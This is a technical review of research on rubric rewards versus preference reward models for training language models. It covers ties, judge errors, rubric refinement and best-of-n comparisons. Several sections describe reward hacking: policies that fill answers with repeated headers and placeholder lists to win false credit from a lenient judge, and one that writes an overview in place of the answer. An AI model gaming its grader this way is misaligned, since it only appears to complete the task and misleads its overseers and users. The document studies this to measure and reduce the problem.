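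The true reward under a tie therefore levels off rather than falling. More generally, if the best share $c$ of responses ties, the ideal policy stops at $\ln(1/c)$ nats with a mean true reward of $1 - c/2$. In Beirami and colleagues' example with two equally likely outputs, best-of-n likewise levels off at a win rate of 0.75.

Ties are better than reversals only if the judge gives the same score to responses that deserve it. Suppose eight responses each deserve 10/11, but the judge wrongly credits one with the missing criterion and scores it 11/11. After GRPO standardizes the rewards, that response's reward, now called its advantage, is +2.65, and the other seven each have −0.38. These advantages would be the same if the criterion were worth a tenth as much, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. The wrong verdict therefore causes a full-sized policy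 update from a group whose advantages should all have been zero.

The same scaling problem appeared in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of language models that recommend items to users. When the reward was the share of 40 people who had named an item, one person's choice could receive the same advantage as a choice that all 40 shared. The paper treats this calculation as a worst case. One training run diverged, but another with a length control trained normally. A judge can also push the policy the wrong way when the responses in a group are nearly tied. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that judge error can turn a positive advantage negative when the error is about as large as the response's true distance from the group's mean.

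Whether such errors make the true reward fall again depends on which responses they favor. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the policy may shift among the tied responses, but its mean true reward stays near 0.95. If the judge tends to give undeserved credit to the weaker responses in the group, for example because they are longer and mention more things, its errors rank responses that the rubric left tied, and rank them in the wrong order. Continued optimization then lowers the true reward from 0.95 toward 0.90, just as a reversal would. Even a small bias is enough if the optimization is strong. At $\beta$ = 0.001, an average reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the probability of the favored response relative to the other by about 22,000.

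### Refining a rubric with strong responses

Zhang and colleagues try to remove ties at the top by adding criteria that separate strong responses. One example is a medical question about a young girl who has repeated pain at the inner corner of her eye and has long used decongestants. She now has violent chills, double vision when looking to the side, and a congested optic disc. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes. The initial rubric has nine criteria worth 20 points. Both responses meet every criterion except including a medical disclaimer, so they tie at 18.

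The refined rubric has twelve criteria worth 27 points. The new ones include these:

| Criterion | Weight | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that urgent imaging is required to confirm the diagnosis | 2 | met | not met |
| Notes that other cranial nerves may be affected | 1 | met | not met |
| Avoids an incorrect primary diagnosis | 3 | met | met |

Response 1 now scores 25/27 and response 2 scores 22/27. Checking for a request for imaging is sensible in an emergency like this. However, both criteria that separate the responses are presence criteria, and the example includes no independent judgment of which response is better. It therefore shows that refinement can break a tie, but not that it favors the better response.

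The algorithm starts with an initial rubric and a pool of candidate responses to the prompt. In each round it

1. scores every candidate with the current rubric,
2. takes the two with the highest scores, and
3. shows them to a language model along with the prompt and the rubric, and asks for a better rubric.

GPT-4.1 revises the rubric and may add, rewrite, split or delete criteria. It is told that the current rubric doesn't separate high-quality responses well enough, but not which of the two responses is better, so it has to decide which differences matter. Repeating the process focuses the revisions on the current top responses.

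The researchers varied the quality and diversity of the candidates. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For a diverse pool, they collected responses from 16 leading models. On health prompts, great pairs accounted for 56 percent of the changes that split a complex criterion into parts, and good pairs for 44 percent. For changes that added penalties for mistakes, those shares were roughly reversed. Better candidates therefore only modestly changed the types of criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote.

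*Rubricon* (2026) describes another method for writing rubrics, in which refinement is meant to give a rubric headroom, the ability to still detect meaningful differences when future models write better responses. The paper also warns against adding criteria without limit, because each one costs money to check and gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. An alternative is to keep the rubric and change how its verdicts are turned into a score. Yazdani and colleagues estimate how difficult each criterion is and infer a response's quality from its whole pattern of verdicts. This reduced ties to 3.6 percent of pairs on medical prompts but only to 19.1 percent on science prompts.

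### Accuracy on strong and weak pairs

Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 of their training prompts to test whether refinement improves the ranking of strong responses. They drew strong pairs from Qwen3-8B and weak pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base, their starting policy. They checked how often each rubric ranked a pair in the same order as GPT-4.1, using the majority result of five gradings and counting ties as wrong.

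| Rubric | Strong pairs | Weak pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Refining the rubrics with four great pairs raised accuracy by 8.9 points on strong pairs and 2.7 on weak pairs, so it helped most where the researchers intended. One great pair also helped mostly on strong pairs (5.5 points against 0.5), while one good pair helped about equally on both (1.9 and 1.7 points). The rubrics built from four great and diverse pairs trained the best policies, even though they scored 1.3 points lower on strong pairs than the rubrics built from four great pairs. If the test used one pair per prompt, each figure would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so this difference may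 be due to chance.

Every accuracy figure for strong pairs is below the 50 percent expected from a coin flip. This doesn't make the rubrics worse than chance, because accuracy also counts against them any ties, which a coin never produces. But accuracy doesn't separate ties from reversals, the distinction that matters most in the theory. If, hypothetically, the initial rubric tied on 40 percent of strong pairs and the refined one on 20 percent, reversals would have risen from 19.7 to 30.8 percent of pairs. Accuracy would still have risen, because refinement would have replaced ties with a mixture of correct rankings and reversals. If ties had stayed at 40 percent, reversals would instead have fallen to 10.8 percent. The paper doesn't report the share of ties, so its accuracy figures can't show whether refinement increased or reduced reversals.

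### Does the theory favor rubrics?

Theorem 1 applies equally to a rubric, a preference model, a single overall score from a judge, or any other proxy. It implies an advantage for rubrics only if they rank the best responses more accurately than the alternatives do. Zhang and colleagues expect this because a rubric can draw on a stronger model's responses without rewarding their style, but a rubric can't rank responses that it scores equally.

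In the worked example, if the best 10 percent of responses tie under a rubric, strong optimization leads to a mean true reward of 0.95, the same as choosing at random among them. A preference model that finds the same 10 percent will do better than the rubric if the responses it scores highest average above 0.95, and worse if they average below it. The preference model can therefore match the rubric without ranking these responses accurately, as long as it doesn't tend to score the weaker ones higher.

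Some evidence suggests that learned reward models seldom fail badly among the responses they score highest. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five public sets of tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. Responses in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than the average response in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task set, all involving programming. Overall ranking accuracy predicted where limiting $n$ would help about as well as their measure of the top-scoring responses did, so errors at the top and elsewhere tended to occur in the same models. This weakens the case for looking only at the best responses. However, 32 samples amount to at most 2.5 nats of optimization, and the tasks had correct answers, unlike most tasks for which developers write rubrics.

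Rubric rewards have one theoretical advantage that doesn't depend on how well they rank responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no better than the starting model. A rubric reward can't exceed 1, which rules this out. But the preference-trained reward models measured in the paper also looked light-tailed, so the advantage may matter little in practice.

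The accuracy test included only rubrics, so it can't show whether they rank the best responses more accurately than preference models do. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on GPT-4.1's preferences for their medical experiments but didn't report how well those models ranked the strong pairs. A preference model that scored above 49.2 percent with few ties would count against the idea that rubrics are more accurate on these pairs, and one that ranked most of them in the wrong order would support it.

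## Direct comparisons of rubrics and preference models

Papers that propose rubric methods often treat the question as settled. *CDRRM* (2026) asserts that training on the Bradley-Terry objective "inherently predisposes the model to reward hacking". *Open Rubric System* (2026) claims that a single score can amplify overoptimization and cites the 2022 scaling-law paper as support, but that paper didn't test rubrics. Chen and colleagues credit Zhang and colleagues with proving that single-score reward models can't reliably tell excellent responses from good ones. The theorem doesn't show this, because it applies to any proxy, including rubrics.

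At least four studies have optimized against both kinds of reward, and their results are more mixed than these claims suggest.

### Plain and refined rubrics against preference models

Zhang and colleagues trained some policies in medicine against rubric rewards and others against preference reward models. All the policies started from Qwen3-8B-Base and used GRPO for two passes over the same 5,000 prompts, with 16 responses per prompt and the same KL penalty. GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, so the penalty restrains both kinds of policy to a similar degree.

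GPT-4.1 supplied the preference labels used to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It also wrote the rubrics, which GPT-4.1-mini applied. The win rate is the share of 1,000 new prompts on which GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Training signal | Responses used to build it, per prompt | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
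| None (starting policy) | none | 10.8% | 0.1721 |
| Imitation of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 0.3094 |
| Preference model, on-policy | 2 from the starting policy | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| Preference model, off-policy | 2 from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Preference model, both | 2 from each | 30.7% | 0.3032 |
| Initial rubric | none | 21.7% | 0.3004 |
| Rubric refined with one good pair | 2 from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.4% | 0.2912 |
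| Rubric refined with one great pair | 2 from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 0.3163 |
| Rubric refined with four great pairs | a pool from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 0.3348 |
| Rubric refined with four great and diverse pairs | 16 from leading models | 34.4% | 0.3513 |

A plain rubric has a win rate 5.1 points lower than the on-policy preference model's and roughly matches it on HealthBench. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the choice of test prompts probably doesn't explain the 5.1-point gap. The best refined rubrics beat every preference model on both measures. But their 3.7-point lead in win rate over the strongest preference model is less than twice the lead's standard error, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

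The best refined rubrics lead both in GPT-4.1's verdicts, which favor the preference models, and on HealthBench, which favors the rubrics. This agreement matters more than the size of the lead because it shows that the rubrics' advantage doesn't depend on a favorable reference. HealthBench is still an imperfect check, since its two sets of criteria gave conflicting results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

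The rewards were not all based on the same responses. The fairest comparison in the table is between the off-policy preference model and the rubric refined with one great pair, since GPT-4.1 saw two Gemini 2.5 Pro responses per prompt in both cases. Training on the rubric gave a win rate 4.1 points higher and a HealthBench score 0.037 higher. This supports the argument that a rubric can draw on a stronger model's answers without rewarding their style. But training the policy to imitate Gemini's responses did almost as well, with a win rate of 25.8 percent. No rubric was refined with the starting policy's own responses, so there is none to compare directly with the on-policy preference model.

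The best rubrics drew on 16 responses per prompt from a range of leading models and on several rounds of revision by GPT-4.1. The preference models used two or four responses per prompt, and GPT-4.1 chose between the responses in each pair only once. Part of the rubrics' final lead may therefore come from the additional responses and revision.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that preference models improve with larger and more varied datasets, and that other teams have used up to 20 million samples. Extrapolating the rule from Aouad and colleagues far beyond the 300,000 comparisons they tested gives a peak gain about 40 percent higher with 20 million comparisons than with 5,000. Specialized fields such as medicine rarely have so many comparisons, so developers there may care more about performance with little data. The result supports refined rubrics for those developers, but it is much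 weaker evidence for using them to train a general assistant when a large preference dataset is available.

The judge is another advantage for the rubrics. GPT-4.1-mini applies its own medical knowledge to every response, while the 8-billion-parameter preference model has to learn what good answers look like mostly from a few thousand labels. GPT-4.1-mini is also from the same family as GPT-4.1, which both writes the rubrics and picks the winners. Using GPT-4.1 for both suits comparisons between rubrics. In a comparison with preference models, however, any preferences the two GPT models share could influence the rubric run through both the criteria and the judge's grades, but would reach the preference model only through its labels.

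Medicine may also have been a hard case for plain rubrics. The initial rubric beat imitation by 11.2 points in finance but lost to it by 4.1 in medicine. A plain rubric might therefore have done better against a preference model in finance, but Zhang and colleagues didn't train one there.

### Long runs with refined rubrics

The final scores in the table don't show whether a policy with a low score had already passed its peak or was still improving slowly.

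Zhang and colleagues extended some runs in medicine and finance to look for the peak. Policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly in both win rate and benchmark score. Policies trained on rubrics refined repeatedly with diverse responses kept their gains much longer, and overoptimization appeared only late in training. The decline on HealthBench and the finance benchmark PRBench shows that the early peak did not just reflect GPT-4.1's preferences.

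These runs compare rubrics only with each other. They support the claim that refinement delays overoptimization, but the paper includes no preference model's curve to support its broader claim that rubric rewards "substantially mitigate" it. The long runs also used a different warm-up from the runs in the table, so the table's preference models can't be compared directly with the rubrics' curves.

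The horizontal axis shows training steps, so a reward can look more resistant to overoptimization simply because the policy learns from it slowly. This is less of a concern here if refinement reduced ties, as the researchers intended, because the refined rubrics would then have resisted overoptimization for more steps despite stronger optimization.

### Best-of-n with fixed questions

Two studies plotted both kinds of reward against the number of samples. In the older one, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, replaced the usual learned score with ratings on 13 fixed questions, such as whether a response is factually correct, detailed enough or too long. A language model rates each response from 1 to 10 on every question. A logistic regression then uses preference pairs to fit a coefficient $\lambda_c$ for each rating $r_c$, plus one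 for the response's length:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_c \lambda_c\,(r_c(A) - r_c(B))}}$$

This is a Bradley-Terry model with 14 adjustable coefficients instead of billions of weights. It isn't quite a rubric, because the questions are the same for every prompt, the answers are ratings rather than yes or no, and the weights come from data. But it tests a central claim in the case for rubrics, that limiting what can earn reward makes the reward harder to exploit.

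Go and colleagues compared two unusually closely matched rewards. One version of the new reward used ratings from Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters, and the standard preference model was a fine-tuned copy of the same model. Both were trained on labels from a conventional preference model, which other developers had trained on more data and which also served as the reference. Go and colleagues then used best-of-n sampling to choose among up to 256 responses to each of 100 prompts, or at most 4.5 nats of optimization. They ran the test on two datasets, one of conversations with an assistant (HH-RLHF) and one of replies to online posts (SHP).

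| Reward | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 questions, rated by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| 13 questions, rated by Flan-T5-XL | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard preference model | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The rank correlation compares the average proxy and reference scores across values of $n$. The average proxy score rises with $n$ by construction, so a correlation of 1 means that the reference score also rose with every increase in $n$. The standard model's 0.057 on SHP means that more samples did not consistently improve the reference score. With Flan-T5-XL's ratings, the reference score rose almost throughout. The reference was a single-score preference model, so the test is unlikely to have favored explicit questions.

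The GPT-3.5 figures are less informative than they appear because the researchers tested that version only up to $n = 16$, or 1.8 nats, where a reward has had little chance to fail. A rank correlation also doesn't show where any peak occurs or how high it is.

The win rates, taken at the endpoint $n = 16$, measure how often Claude 2 preferred the selected response to a random one from the same set. On HH-RLHF, the ratings from Flan-T5-XL beat the standard model by 15.4 points, more than three times the standard error of the difference. On SHP, their 1.6-point lead is well within the noise.

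Go and colleagues attribute the robustness partly to the small number of coefficients. They fitted two copies of each reward to separate halves of the data. The two copies of the new reward agreed closely, even on responses that one copy had selected from 256, and about 500 comparisons were enough for stable agreement. Two standard preference models disagreed much more, especially with little data. In a large network, more of the score depends on chance features of the training sample, and best-of-n selects the responses whose scores are raised by those features.

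Explicit questions can still receive weights that make little sense. On HH-RLHF, the version with Flan-T5-XL gave readability a coefficient of −0.120 and relevance −0.056, so a more readable and relevant answer lost points if its other ratings stayed the same. Overlap between the questions may explain the negative coefficients, and a developer can see the problem by reading the 14 coefficients.

### Best-of-n with a learned rubric judge

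The newer curves come from Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Arrow*. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one to write a rubric for each prompt and one to judge responses by it. After a warm-up on existing rubrics and verdicts from GPT-5-mini, they alternated between two kinds of training on preference pairs:

1. With the rubric writer fixed, the judge earns reward when it scores the preferred response above the other response's average, or the rejected response below it.
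2. With the judge fixed, the rubric writer earns reward for a rubric under which the judge ranks the preferred response higher. A small bonus favors shorter rubrics.

The rubric reward is learned from the same kind of data as a Bradley-Terry model, so any advantage it has over such a model can't come simply from avoiding preference labels.

Rubric-Arrow also changes how verdicts become a score. Instead of counting a criterion as 1 or 0, it uses the judge's probability of answering "true" minus its probability of answering "false":

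$$d_i = p_i^{\text{true}} - p_i^{\text{false}} \qquad\qquad R = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In the chicken example, a judge that wrongly credited response B with the warning about the counter gave it 11/11, ahead of response A's 10/11. Suppose the judge had assigned that verdict a probability of only 55 percent and all the others 100 percent. The criterion would then count 0.10 for B, whose score would drop to 0.75. Response A would lose a full point for the missing time estimate and score 0.82, so it would win. But if the judge assigned its mistaken verdict a probability above two-thirds, B would still win.

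Jiang and colleagues checked whether the finer scores break ties correctly. On InFoBench, a benchmark of detailed instructions, the scores ordered 98 of 140 tied pairs correctly. On IFBench, they ordered 68 of 115 correctly, while random probabilities ordered 67 correctly. The judge's confidence was therefore clearly useful on InFoBench but hardly better than chance on IFBench. As with refined rubrics, breaking ties can also create reversals. It may also open another route for exploitation, since a policy can now raise its reward by making the judge more certain of a criterion it has already met.

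The best-of-n test used 100 prompts from WildBench, a collection of real user requests. A frontier model scored the selected responses with WildBench's own rubric and served as the oracle, or reference reward. The researchers report that Skywork, a preference reward model, and Rubric-RM, a rubric reward, both "begin to degrade after N=8", or about 1.2 nats. Rubric-Arrow, also a rubric reward, continued to follow the oracle closely.

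"Degrade" suggests that the two curves fall, but by the caption's criterion, any failure to keep up with the oracle is a sign of overoptimization. That criterion is too broad. The oracle curve shows the best available response to each prompt, so it can only rise as $n$ grows. A reward that chose at random would have a flat curve and drop further behind the oracle, even though the responses it chose got no worse.

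If both curves do fall, a preference model and a rubric reward are both overoptimized at the same value of $n$. A rubric-based oracle should, if anything, have favored Rubric-RM. The contrast between the two rubric rewards suggests that how developers train a rubric judge and turn its verdicts into scores can matter more than whether the reward has written criteria. The test doesn't separate the effect of the new scoring rule from that of the alternating training.

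### Trained policies on general instructions

Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on several rewards. They averaged the final scores on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions about format, and AlpacaEval, where a language model chooses between whole answers. The average was 56.1 before training, 63.0 with Skywork and 65.4 with Rubric-Arrow. Rubric-Arrow beat Skywork on every component, including length-corrected AlpacaEval (49.3 against 45.6). But RIFL, another rubric reward, averaged only 61.9.

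Model size doesn't explain Rubric-Arrow's lead as easily as it might explain the result in the medical study, because the Skywork preference model had 8 billion parameters, as did each of Rubric-Arrow's two components. The Skywork model probably had plenty of training data too, since it comes from one of the projects that Zhang and colleagues cite for preference models trained on very large datasets. However, the policies made only one pass over the training prompts, and the results were measured only at the end of training, so the comparison can't show which reward would have failed first.

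In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave each of 130,000 user instructions a weighted checklist. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote each checklist by looking at responses of varying quality and listing the ways they could fail. The same model then scored two new responses to each instruction 25 times on every item, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where possible, a small program checked exact requirements, such as a required keyword.

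The policy trained on preference pairs labeled with these scores, not on the scores themselves. The researchers kept the 40 percent of pairs that differed most on at least one item, labeled the response with the higher total as the winner, and applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the winner in each fixed pair more likely relative to the loser. They repeated the process with two well-known reward models as labelers: a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model and ArmoRM, which combines several learned rewards. In the next table, the second figure for Arena-Hard adjusts for style, and the second for AlpacaEval adjusts for length. The FollowBench figure is how often a response met all the constraints.

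| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 / 42.8 | 33.5 / 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 / 50.3 | 44.8 / 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 / 46.4 | 37.6 / 38.1 |
| Qwen 72B without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 / 44.4 | 28.8 / 33.4 |
| Qwen 72B with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 / 48.4 | 36.2 / 37.1 |

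Checklists were the only source of labels that improved the policy on every benchmark. They gave the best results on the three benchmarks that check whether a response follows specific instructions, while Skywork gave the best results on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which compare whole answers. Each reward did best on the benchmarks most like it, so "better than reward models" is too broad a summary.

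Length and heavy formatting explain only part of Skywork's lead over checklists. Adjusting for length cut Skywork's gain on AlpacaEval from 11.3 to 5.3 points, but adjusting for style on Arena-Hard increased its gain from 3.8 to 7.5. Skywork stayed ahead of checklists after both adjustments.

Both reward models also outperformed checklists in most categories of RewardBench, which measures how often a reward picks the preferred response. Yet training on their labels made the policy worse at following precise instructions. Consistent with the theory in the previous section, overall accuracy on pairs was a poor guide to the effects of training.

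This study applies little optimization pressure because the rewards label each pair once, before training begins. Under GRPO, they would score new responses throughout training. Even so, Viswanathan and colleagues saw signs of reward hacking in their first experiments, where the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. They then added a criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly and in a suitable tone. Checklist quality therefore mattered even under weak optimization.

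After DPO, Rubric-Arrow averaged 50.7 across the four Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval figures, compared with 47.9 for Skywork, 44.1 for checklists and 43.2 for ArmoRM. This seems to remove Skywork's advantage in whole-answer comparisons. However, Jiang and colleagues copied the results for the other three from earlier papers. The figures match those of Viswanathan and colleagues, so they are not a second test of the larger Skywork model. The two teams also used different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes over the data. When Jiang and colleagues re-ran the InFoBench evaluation for the untrained policy and the checklist policy, they got scores 2.1 and 2.6 points lower than the published ones, so small differences between copied and new results mean little. Their GRPO runs are better evidence because they trained all of those policies themselves.

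### The effect of the criteria apart from the judge

Two of the studies tested how much the criteria contribute by having the same judge give one overall score without them.

Go and colleagues also tested asking Flan-T5-XL only how helpful each response was. On HH-RLHF, best-of-16 with this single rating had a win rate of 70.7 percent, compared with 74.2 percent for the full set of detailed questions and 58.8 percent for the standard preference model. Most of the improvement over the preference model therefore came from using a general language model to rate responses. The detailed questions added 3.5 points, which is less than the standard error of that difference.

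Go and colleagues suspect that their preference dataset was too small for the standard model. Their reference models support this, since they also give a single score but were trained on more data. The HH-RLHF reference model had a win rate of 82.9 percent, slightly above even the version with GPT-3.5. On SHP, the reference model's win rate was 61.9 percent, between the two versions with explicit questions. These results, too, come only from $n = 16$, so they don't show whether a single score would have performed as well as detailed questions at $n = 256$.

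In the study by Viswanathan and colleagues, the criteria made a larger difference. The 72-billion-parameter judge gave better labels with a checklist than without one on all five benchmarks, and training on its labels without a checklist made the policy worse on six of the seven figures in the table. The checking programs contributed only part of the improvement, since the FollowBench score without them was 73.8, still 3.5 points higher than with the judge alone. A checklist may help more here because the instructions contain many separate requirements that an overall impression can miss. In one of the paper's examples, the judge without a checklist gave 100 points both to a correct Spanish translation and to a string of fragments in several languages.

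Zhang and colleagues did not test GPT-4.1-mini without a rubric, but their results show how much a rubric's content matters. With the same judge, refining the rubric raised the win rate in medicine from 21.7 percent, below that of the weakest preference model, to 34.4 percent, above that of the strongest.

### The comparisons side by side

None of the four studies trained policies against both a rubric reward and a preference model until each policy's reference score began to fall. Showing that rubrics delay overoptimization in reinforcement learning would require that comparison.

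| Study | Reward with explicit criteria | Preference reward model | Reference reward | Curve or endpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and colleagues | 13 questions with learned weights | Flan-T5-XL, 3B, same labels | Preference model that supplied the labels | Best-of-n curve up to 256 (16 with GPT-3.5) | Explicit questions followed the reference more closely |
| Go and colleagues | Same | Same | Claude 2 | Endpoint at best-of-16 | Explicit questions ahead on HH-RLHF, no clear difference on SHP with the same base model |
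| Zhang and colleagues | Initial rubric, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | Llama, 8B, on-policy pairs | GPT-4.1 and HealthBench | Endpoint after GRPO | Preference model ahead on win rate, level on HealthBench |
| Zhang and colleagues | Best refined rubric, same judge | Llama, 8B, all three versions | GPT-4.1 and HealthBench | Endpoint after GRPO | Refined rubric ahead on both |
| Zhang and colleagues | Initial and refined rubrics | None | GPT-4.1, HealthBench and PRBench | Curve over training steps | Refined rubrics peaked later |
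| Viswanathan and colleagues | Checklists, Qwen 72B as judge | Skywork, 27B, and ArmoRM, 8B (several combined rewards) | Five benchmarks | Endpoint after DPO | Checklists ahead on specific instructions, Skywork on whole answers |
| Jiang and colleagues | Rubric-Arrow and Rubric-RM | Skywork | Frontier model with WildBench's rubric | Best-of-n curve | Skywork and Rubric-RM degraded after 8 samples, Rubric-Arrow did not |
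| Jiang and colleagues | Rubric-Arrow and RIFL | Skywork, 8B | IFEval and AlpacaEval | Endpoint after GRPO | Rubric-Arrow 65.4, Skywork 63.0, RIFL 61.9 |

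## Long training against a rubric and the judge's errors

Zhang and colleagues delayed overoptimization by refining the rubric while keeping the same judge. Three later studies examined the judge. Two trained policies for hundreds of steps on ordinary rubrics and compared the training judge's verdicts with those of stronger models. The third planted known biases in a judge to see which a policy would find. None of these studies trained a policy against a preference reward model.

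### The rise and fall at three policy sizes

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts from RubricHub, a collection of prompts with machine-written rubrics. The medical rubrics average about 30 criteria and the science rubrics about 27. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested each policy on new questions, and both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers by the same criteria. The medical questions were the 1,000 in HealthBench-Hard, and the science questions came from the ResearchQA benchmark. None of the test rubrics shared a criterion with the training rubrics.

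For the 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench-Hard, the two judges' scores first rose together. The reference reward, scored by Claude, peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72 percent. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On ResearchQA, the reference reward fell much more steeply, losing 21.5 points by step 600.

The smaller policies followed the same pattern. The next table covers only the runs without Rubric Dropout, the paper's proposed remedy. The last column gives false credits as a share of all criteria, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

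| Test | Policy | Peak reference score | Mean over steps 400–600 | Difference | False credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 3.0 | 40.4% |
| HealthBench-Hard | 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 4.7 | 47.1% |
| HealthBench-Hard | 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 3.5 | 57.6% |
| ResearchQA | 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 17.1 | 37.3% |
| ResearchQA | 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 21.6 | 46.7% |
| ResearchQA | 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 15.9 | 48.3% |

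On ResearchQA, each policy lost between a quarter and about a third of its peak score, which is far more than noise would explain. The medical declines are less certain. A peak is the highest of about 30 noisy evaluations, so it would be somewhat above the later average even if the policy had stopped changing. Almost every configuration was also run only once. The researchers repeated a 4-billion-parameter medical run with dropout, and the late averages were 26.2 and 23.1. That difference is as large as the medical decline at 8 billion parameters. But the decline appeared at all three model sizes, and another team found a similar one on the full HealthBench.

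Judged against Claude's verdicts, the training judge's errors almost all favored the policy. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, accepted 87.7 percent of the positively weighted HealthBench-Hard criteria for the 8-billion-parameter policy, while Claude accepted 48.7 percent. Claude rejected nearly half of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted. These false credits made up 41.5 percent of all the positively weighted criteria, while GPT-4o-mini rejected only 2.5 percent that Claude accepted. On ResearchQA, the corresponding figures were 43.4 and 0.1 percent.

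By late in training, the answers had become largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. In science, every late answer ran to the length limit, so part of the steep fall on ResearchQA may come from answers that were cut off before they reached the substance.

### Why fixed judge errors can't make the curves diverge

A constant difference in strictness between Claude and GPT-4o-mini can't explain the divergence, because it would shift a curve without changing its shape. The same conclusion holds for a more realistic kind of fixed error. Suppose a judge wrongly credits a fixed share $\rho^+$ of the criteria that a response fails and wrongly rejects a fixed share $\rho^-$ of those it meets. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, give the formula for a single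 verdict. Averaged over equally weighted criteria, of which the response truly meets a share $q$, the expected score is

$$S = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,q$$

For example, take a judge that wrongly credits 40 percent of unmet criteria and never rejects a met one.

| Criteria truly met | Judge's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 58% | 28 points |
| 60% | 76% | 16 points |
| 50% | 70% | 20 points |

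The gap changes even though the judge's error rates do not. A low-quality response has more unmet criteria that the judge can credit by mistake, which may partly explain why the smaller policies in the first table received more false credits. But with fixed error rates, the judge's score rises and falls with $q$, provided that $\rho^+ + \rho^- < 1$. If one judge's score rises while the other's falls, the error rates of at least one judge must have changed during training.

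We can't tell from the curves alone which judge changed. GPT-4o-mini may have scored more leniently because the policy learned to write text that it wrongly credits. Or Claude may have scored more harshly, for instance because it marks down the headers and lists the policy had adopted, while the quality of the content stayed the same. The placeholder lists make the first explanation more likely, since any careful reader would mark them down.

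A judge's error rates can also change simply because the answers get better. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that no policy had trained against. Without an answer key, it rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent of those from a strong one.

Fixed error rates do fairly little damage in training. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes $\rho^+$ and leaves a weaker signal in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, although they can lower the final result when training time is limited. The serious failures came from errors that the policy could learn to trigger.

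### One rubric and two judges

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate the judge's part in the decline. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model that costs much more to run, and did the same with science prompts. Within each subject, both runs used the same prompts, rubrics and training settings.

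Three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses by the same rubrics to produce the reference reward. Because only the judge differs, any gap between the proxy and reference rewards comes from the judges' verdicts, not the rubric.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 percent of medical verdicts and 75.8 percent of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1 percent in both subjects. False credits made up 10.3 percent of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts and 19.8 percent of its science verdicts, compared with 4.8 and 5.5 percent for GPT-OSS-120B.

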